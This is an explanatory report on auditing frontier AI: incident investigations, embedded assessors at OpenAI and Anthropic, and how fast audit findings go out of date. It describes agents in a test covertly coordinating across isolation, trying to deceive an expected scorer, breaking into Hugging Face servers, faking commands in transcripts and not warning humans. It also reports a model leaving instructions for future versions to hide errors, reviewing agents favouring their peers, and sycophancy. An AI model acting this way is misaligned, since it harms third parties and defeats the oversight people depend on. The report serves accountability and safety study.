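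OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into by the intended route. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents with impossible tasks found that they could create folders in a shared store of software packages, and that other agents could read the folder names. They began leaving messages this way, and about 1,200 agents eventually used the resulting message board.

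Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that got the flag by the wrong route. They then put much of their work into fooling this scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flag.

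The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project, as the agents hoped to learn there how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined in. A large share stopped suddenly early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

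The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. The investigators searched the transcripts for attempts to warn a human and found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered it, but none in which an agent did so. At least 96 transcripts also contained faked entries, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR notes that better ones would have been harder to find.

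**Harm before any release.** About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never intended for production, so an audit timed to a release would never have reached it. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, but OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test. No customer was using the research model or this version of Sol.

There had been warnings as early as May, when OpenAI says agents were using unauthorised message boards during training. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage in the package store, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which wiped the messages, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the following evening agents were again leaving each other messages. An outsider reading OpenAI's incident records that week might have asked whether replacing the store was enough to stop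 the messages.

**Reliability of the findings.** The three investigators could not have read this much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt later described the agents' outputs as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

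Sol also tended to favour the agent it was reading about. One agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team had a second Sol agent review the episode, it suggested that the first Sol agent might have made the behaviour sound too alarming, since the other agents on the message board had approved it. Sol had itself taken part in the attack under investigation. METR saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed one.

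Some findings deserve more trust than others. The figure of 1,200 agents closely matches the result of a plain text search. The figure of 700 attackers comes from Sol's classification of the transcripts, and the account of the agents' motives depends on excerpts that Sol mostly chose. Agents could also have altered the records, because by 19 July they had administrator control over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks tampering is unlikely but can't rule it out.

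OpenAI limited the investigation in other ways. It set the dates, and the team agreed to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigation did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

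METR also discloses that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell from a list of redactions whether an investigator softened any wording.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower ones could supply the basic facts sooner.

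### Inspection by a regulator

A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The commenter argued that if companies won't grant this access voluntarily, the law should require it after sufficiently severe incidents.

A regulator with such powers could ask for everything described so far, including customer logs, internal messages and interviews with staff. A company can't refuse a lawful demand, but it can contest the demand in court, argue about its scope or deliver more documents than the regulator's staff can read. How much a regulator may demand depends on the country and the law. After the Grok images spread, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigating whether the images broke local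 laws. Official investigators can ask what the company knew and when, which CCDH couldn't learn from a sample of pictures.

### Legal protection for outside testers

The leading developers' terms of service prohibit much independent safety research, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. A researcher who tries without permission to get round the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, to see whether the model would help with an attack, could lose their account or face legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning a promise that people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules won't be penalised for it.

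Researchers who look for ordinary security flaws already have some protection in the United States. In 2022, the Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. Its definition of good faith covers people who access a computer only to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It also isn't obvious that checking whether a chatbot will produce sexual images of real people counts as "security" research.

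Musk's X sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed X's claims that CCDH had broken the terms of service by collecting posts automatically, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. (The institute had filed a brief arguing that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to punish criticism.) An appeal was still pending in January 2026, when CCDH published its count of Grok images. Even if a small organisation wins a case like this, the expense could keep it from attempting another study.

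In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. They promise to take no legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support the researcher if someone else makes a claim over the authorised work (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, 2026).

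This is useful, but adoption is voluntary, and a company that expects embarrassing findings has little reason to sign. The promise also covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Someone testing an agent that can use the internet may need protection from people who never agreed to the test. The agents in the ExploitGym test ended up inside Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI could not have authorised that access.

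### Whether a later check comes too late

One objection to all these checks is that they come after the harm. Grok had already posted the images when CCDH drew its sample, and no audit could delete the copies people had saved.

Defenders of later checks reply that some harms appear only in real use. The Grok case only partly supports this. Before launch, a tester with one photograph could have found in ten minutes that Grok would edit a photo of a stranger to show them in a bikini. It would have been much harder to foresee that the company's owner would joke about it and that millions of requests would follow.

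The Hugging Face attack is better evidence, although it happened during testing. METR thinks that the agents on the message board reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own task, so that others could learn from the result. An assessor who tests one agent at a time would have seen none of this, because it took a very large number of agents working for days on shared infrastructure.

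Records of real use partly avoid the problem of models detecting that they are being tested, because the users and their tasks are real. A finding that comes too late for one victim can still protect later ones if the developer can change or withdraw the system. Developers can't do this with open-weight models, so the objection that checks after release come too late is close to decisive for those models.

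The table below groups incident investigations with checks after release, even when the model was never on sale, because the investigations start from something that has already happened.

| | Before release | After release or an incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Configuration examined** | A final or near-final version, often with some safeguards off, in artificial surroundings | The version people actually use, with its real tools and filters, or the one involved in the incident |
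| **Evidence available** | Test results, the developer's safety documents and sometimes the model's reasoning | Public outputs; also usage logs, incident records and transcripts if the developer agrees or the law compels it |
| **Who controls timing** | The developer, which sets both the testing period and the launch date | Outsiders for tests of a public product; the developer for access to its records; the regulator for an inspection |
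| **What can still be prevented** | Harm from public use, if the developer acts on the findings, but not harm from earlier testing or internal use | Repetition and further spread; very little once people have downloaded the weights |
| **Typical blind spots** | Behaviour that changes when the model notices a test; effects of very large numbers of users or agents; later updates | Private use; incidents nobody noticed; missing or altered logs; internal models that outsiders don't know about |

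## Assessors working inside the developer

In embedded assessment, outside staff work within the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems, so they can in principle follow a model through training, internal use and the decision to release it. Supporters hope to avoid having to choose between an audit before release, which is too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, and an investigation after an incident, when someone has already been harmed.

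The idea predates the incidents of summer 2026. In January 2025 METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which argued that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage the risks. Research on training has since strengthened the argument. Much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that, as this training goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from the user. A tester who gets only the finished model might notice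 that it hides errors, but one who also had the intermediate checkpoints and the grader's scores could look for when the habit appeared and what had rewarded it.

Working inside the developer also helps assessors answer questions about the company's own practices, such as whether a worrying test result reached the people who decided on the release. In September 2026 Apollo Research concluded that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. But this arrangement makes assessors dependent on the developer, which supplies their desks, laptops and permissions and can take them back.

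### The METR and Redwood pilot

OpenAI first tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to stress-test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. According to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA, the researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

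OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions. There are good reasons not to publish the details of holes in a monitoring system, including that future agents might read them. Concealing the redactions is harder to justify, because knowing that a passage is missing doesn't help anyone evade a monitor. In the Hugging Face investigation, which overlapped with the pilot, METR could note removals in the text. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

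### The September pledges and what Anthropic has done since

In an essay in September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories, and Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would follow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee-like access". Neither phrase has an agreed definition. Most people would probably expect an employee to be able to search internal documents, read colleagues' messages and ask them questions in person.

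The two companies then had to turn the promise into contracts. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

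Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with these employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic withheld.

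These terms come close to the pledge, but the ban on seeing details of model architecture could keep assessors from information they need. Suppose a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. The design would be both a valuable trade secret and one of the first things a safety assessor needed to know about. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that such overlaps between trade secrets and safety information regularly cause disputes.

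Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize Anthropic. He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, and says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. Another difference, which Krell doesn't mention, is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks don't choose their examiners.

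So far only that organisation has the employee-level access. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on narrower terms, which Anthropic says it will consider widening afterwards. Anthropic is also working on an agreement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two other chapters of the August report. The first appeared five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so it is weak evidence of what embedded access adds. A better test of the arrangement will come when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic would rather keep private.

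### Three dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was still finalising its own contracts, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 8 October they published a letter to the company's board members and safety committees.

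Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang thinks the remaining staff will conclude that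 anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outsiders could be next.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter describes. OpenAI also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, generally keeps employment matters private, and remains committed to embedding outside assessors.

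OpenAI has not publicly described the further breach, so outsiders cannot judge how serious it was. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, concedes that there can be legal and ethical reasons for such silence, but he is sceptical of the company, as were most of the outsiders he saw discussing the case. Whoever is right, the case makes embedded assessment harder, because an employee who knows something awkward has to decide whether to tell an assessor after seeing a security guard walk the company's main contact with METR out of the building. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which also included keeping the September commitment.

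### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that developers signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo and Transluce have published their own terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Most of what is known about the METR and Goodfire agreements comes from OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length.

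| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Four months | Not specified | Six weeks from early December; a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 | Not specified |
| **Staff** | Six | Not specified | Number not specified; OpenAI approves each person | Interpretability researchers, number not specified |
| **Subject** | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether this would be detectable | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and improving alignment |
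| **Access** | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code, training data, training records and monitoring alerts, all within agreed claims, models and periods | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chain of thought; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not defined further |
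| **Choice of interviewees** | OpenAI selects them; Apollo can suggest names | Not specified | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Not specified |
| **Redaction and publication** | Two public reports; OpenAI can have confidential evidence redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Not specified | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

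The four engagements are different kinds of work. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, which is useful but isn't an audit of OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

METR will decide what to search for and which experiments to run, but only within a single training run. In October it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, including analysis of internal incidents, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive".

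Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything it learns about such models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so the publication ban covers the kind of model that has already done serious damage. The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that has some authority over the company, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions there too.

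Apollo has the most ambitious subject. OpenAI has broken it down into four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring such behaviour out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about doing it, the reasoning would be detectable.

The third claim will be especially hard to support because it covers everything OpenAI's models have done inside the company, and Apollo will see only the models and periods the two sides agree on. A clean result would show that nobody found an attempt in that part of the records.

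### Apollo's right to state what it could not examine

Apollo negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what they prevented it from finding out. Each of its two reports will include the questions it couldn't assess. This matters because readers of an ordinary audit report can easily assume that a problem it doesn't mention was ruled out. Finding no sign of subversion in internal use, for example, is much weaker evidence if Apollo saw two weeks of logs than if it saw six months.

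The right also applies to what employees tell Apollo in conversation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for several days. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but presumably couldn't repeat what the engineer said. Readers would know roughly where the gap was, but not how bad the missing fact might be.

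OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data simply because they are unfavourable. It can still withhold them for security, to protect intellectual property or because supplying them is technically infeasible, and an outsider often can't tell whether the stated reason is the real one. Apollo can at least put a refusal on record, which may discourage OpenAI from refusing. Transluce has a similar right and plans to list what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. These terms are stronger than those of the METR and Redwood pilot a few months earlier, in the summer.

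*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's public complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI took the job to cover only "one part of one model's training". The article doesn't make clear whether OpenAI cut the scope after signing or had understood it narrowly from the start. If Meinke is right, Apollo's report could support the first of the four claims for only a fraction of one model. Without the right to disclose that limit, Apollo might have had to choose between publishing a misleadingly clean result and abandoning the pilot.

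### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

The assessors' access falls short of what Altman described. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Apollo had said before December that the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have overlooked, but a list drawn up by the company seems unlikely to include everyone who thinks the company has overlooked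 something.

The three dismissed researchers regard the announcement as a retreat from the September commitment and think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni says that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors bargain over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made the promise publicly. The researchers have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support much of their criticism. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four engagements includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

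OpenAI's stated reasons are security, confidentiality, intellectual property and technical difficulty. Developers also fear that outsiders who work inside several companies could carry secrets from one to another. This fear has some basis, since METR has six people at Anthropic and is about to study OpenAI's largest training run. METR has also disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in the first and probed METR's systems in the second, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

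These reasons justify company laptops, staff screening and redaction of technical details, all of which Anthropic requires or could reasonably require too. They justify the list of approved interviewees less well, because a company can protect its secrets by ruling certain topics out of bounds. Restricting interviewees can also keep assessors from speaking to employees who disagree with the official account. Anthropic has as much to lose to a rival, yet it has given METR's team much freer contact with its staff.

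OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can obtain formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This may be true, but the critics could also be right, because assessors can have deep access to some sensitive tools and models without having access like an employee's.

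The assessors mostly defend the pilots as a beginning. In November Apollo called its agreement an ambitious first step towards broader access. Transluce says that it will see information outside evaluators have not generally had, and that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight. They are betting that a limited assessment now will make a fuller one possible later. The Hugging Face investigation, which OpenAI extended twice, offers some precedent for this, but Apollo's complaint in December is evidence against it. Transluce's follow-up in early 2027 should give a clearer indication. Transluce and OpenAI intend it to include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, though the details are still undecided. No other planned work at OpenAI would bring an outsider that close to a release decision.

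## How long an audit stays valid when the model changes

Even an assessor who works in the developer's offices examines particular models during a particular period. By the time the report comes out, customers may be using a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion that was accurate at the time can become misleading within days or weeks.

### What a finding covers

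An audit finding is a claim that one configuration had a certain property when the auditor tested it, under stated assumptions. For example, UK AISI's figure of 29.2% for Astra's attempted supply-chain attacks applies to the scenarios the testers chose, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The test conditions are part of the finding, because adding one sentence to the instructions made the most severe behaviour much rarer without any change to the model.

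After OpenAI updates Astra, the finding is still true of the version UK AISI tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) separates historical measurement from current inference, and only the inference goes out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) uses "temporal validity" for the time during which a result still accurately describes what people get when they call the model by the name the auditor used. A material change is one large enough that the result may no longer describe what they get.

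### An update that passed its tests

Further training by the developer is the most obvious way an audit finding can become invalid. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account.

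OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

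The results of OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model anyway. By Sunday it could see the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

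Within six days, ChatGPT's users went from the old model to the new one, then to the new one with different instructions, and then back to an old one. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't proactively announced it, so an outside auditor who relied on announcements would have had no reason to come back. An auditor who did come back and re-ran OpenAI's own tests would probably have passed the update, since those tests didn't measure what had changed. OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch, and promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

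### Fine-tuning by customers

A customer can also train the model further on its own data to make it better at a particular job. The resulting model has weights that the developer's auditor never saw.

*SafeTune* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors made it refuse fewer harmful requests, even though the purpose was harmless. Refusals fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 96.0% to 81.5% on a second set, AdvBench. The model's score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a hospital that tested only the model's medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

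The share of HarmBench requests the model failed to refuse rose from 13% to 42.5%. Not all of these answers were dangerous; in one case the model just repeated a stock sentence about regulations. A repair method brought refusals back towards the original level in under five seconds and left clinical accuracy about the same. But somebody has to know that the model needs repairing, and the repaired version is yet another configuration.

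*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. Filtering out toxic training data can't prevent this, because the examples aren't toxic.

Fine-tuning doesn't affect the safety of every model in the same way. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from and found no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training. The UltraMedical family became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The result for MedGemma depended on the size of the model. So an auditor can't estimate the safety of every fine-tuned version by subtracting a standard amount from the original model's score.

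The *SafeTune* result comes from a small open model, and a large closed one might hold up better. Its developer may also run separate classifiers on its own servers, which a customer's fine-tuning wouldn't affect. Open weights come with no such protection, and some people publish versions with the refusals deliberately removed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines publicly shared models that include some of these versions alongside ordinary coding models.

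### Instructions, tools, safeguards and computing

The other changes don't alter the weights. The easiest to make is an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In 2025, the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt three times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor who had examined Grok's weights the day before each change would have missed all three.

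Changes to a model's tools and connections can matter as much as changes to the model itself. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, access to a shared package store was enough to let isolated agents act as a group. Any finding about what one isolated agent could do no longer applied, even though the model had not changed.

Developers also replace safeguards without changing the model. Facchini found in Anthropic's documentation that the company redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. A finding about the model's underlying abilities would still hold after this change, but a finding about what the public could get out of it might not. The new filter may well have been better than the old one, but evidence gathered with the old filter wouldn't show that.

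Audit results can also depend on how much computing a model may use on each answer. In Apollo's tests, mentions of being tested were more common in Astra's output at the highest reasoning setting than at a lower one, and UK AISI thinks the models could have done better in its cyber test with more computing. A finding at one setting is therefore weak evidence about another, and customers can often choose the setting.

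### The same name a year later

Developers and hosting companies often sell a dated version of a model, which suggests that the version won't change. Facchini tested this by repeating a fairness audit after a year.

In the audit, a model reads a startup's pitch and decides how much, if anything, to invest. The pitch stays fixed while the founder's name and university vary. Each run took 5,400 calls. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 favoured founders from elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations of the amount invested. In September 2026, with the same dated model name and prompt, the figure was 0.37. A preference for French names over white American ones, 0.30 in the first year, had disappeared. Another run five weeks later gave 0.38 for the university effect, which suggests that the drop wasn't just noise.

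The evidence is decent but not conclusive. Taken together, the nine effects in the audit differed significantly between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single effect differed significantly after adjusting for the small number of founder names and for multiple testing. The 2025 data also don't record which version produced the responses. The cause of the difference is unknown, though OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model.

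Google and Mistral had each retired one of the other three models in the 2025 audit, and the host Together AI had withdrawn the third, DeepSeek's, from the service used for the audit. OpenAI has since announced that it will withdraw GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. From that day, an auditor who had certified all four would hold certificates for models that nobody could call as the auditor had. OpenAI gave three months' notice although its policy is six, and Mistral did the same. (OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason.) None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model.

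A provider can also redirect a model's name to a different model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed the change in its changelog but not in the model's answers, so a buyer who doesn't read changelogs would keep relying on an audit of 3.7.

Sometimes even the provider doesn't know that a model's answers have changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

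### How a statistical test detects a change

An outsider who can't see the weights can still test whether a service behaves as it did before. One way is to repeat a large benchmark every day, but this is expensive. A volunteer project that did this for five models stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Two cheaper methods look only at the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer.

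The first method, from the 2025 study, compares a model's token probabilities at two different times. Before writing a token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write, and some services return the logarithms of the highest few. The tester sends the one-letter prompt "x" several times, records these log probabilities, and does the same later. The values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, because the service processes requests in batches and on different machines. So the tester averages each token's log probability over the earlier requests and over the later ones, then averages the absolute differences across tokens to get a score, S.

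To judge whether the score S could be due to chance, the tester pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the score, repeating this many times. If very few random splits score as high as S, the service has probably changed. In laboratory trials, this test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

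Only 23% of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach return these token probabilities. Their 2026 method needs only the output text. It uses prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first token. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a tied prompt it varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, and then one of the tokens stops appearing.

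The tester finds such prompts by trial and error, records 50 answers to each, and later asks for three more. Three is a small sample, and if the tie is even, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). With five prompts, the chance of this happening on all of them is about one in a thousand, assuming the answers are independent. Chauvin and colleagues found usable prompts for 78% of the 131 services they tried. *You've Changed* (2025) takes a third approach, comparing the statistics of linguistic features in longer samples of text.

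In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services hourly and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which many companies host. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. Nebius AI, one of the two that replied, added that it makes changes regularly. With the later method, they saw lasting changes in 8 of 53 services within 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a completely different model with 14 billion parameters.

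None of the 37 changes was on OpenAI's own service. This is compatible with the audit's result for GPT-4.1, because the monitoring ended in December 2025 and the audit compares September 2025 with September 2026, so the change could have come after the monitoring ended.

The tests are best used as a cheap way to decide when to look more closely, because a positive result shows only that something is different. The cause could be new hardware or a serious loss of safety training. The tests can also miss changes that matter. For example, a new classifier that blocks only dangerous requests wouldn't alter the answer to the prompt "x". A provider that wanted to hide a change could also learn to recognise the test prompts and keep answering them in the old way, though Chauvin and colleagues think getting caught doing this would hurt its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

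### A worked example

Suppose that material changes to a system arrive at random, once every seven weeks on average. The number is only an illustration. In any short stretch of time the chance of a change is that stretch divided by seven weeks, and the finding survives only if no change comes in any of the stretches. The probability that it still holds *t* weeks after the test is then

P(t) = exp(−t/7).

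If the auditor publishes six weeks after testing, the probability that the report still describes the current system on publication is exp(−6/7), or about 42%.

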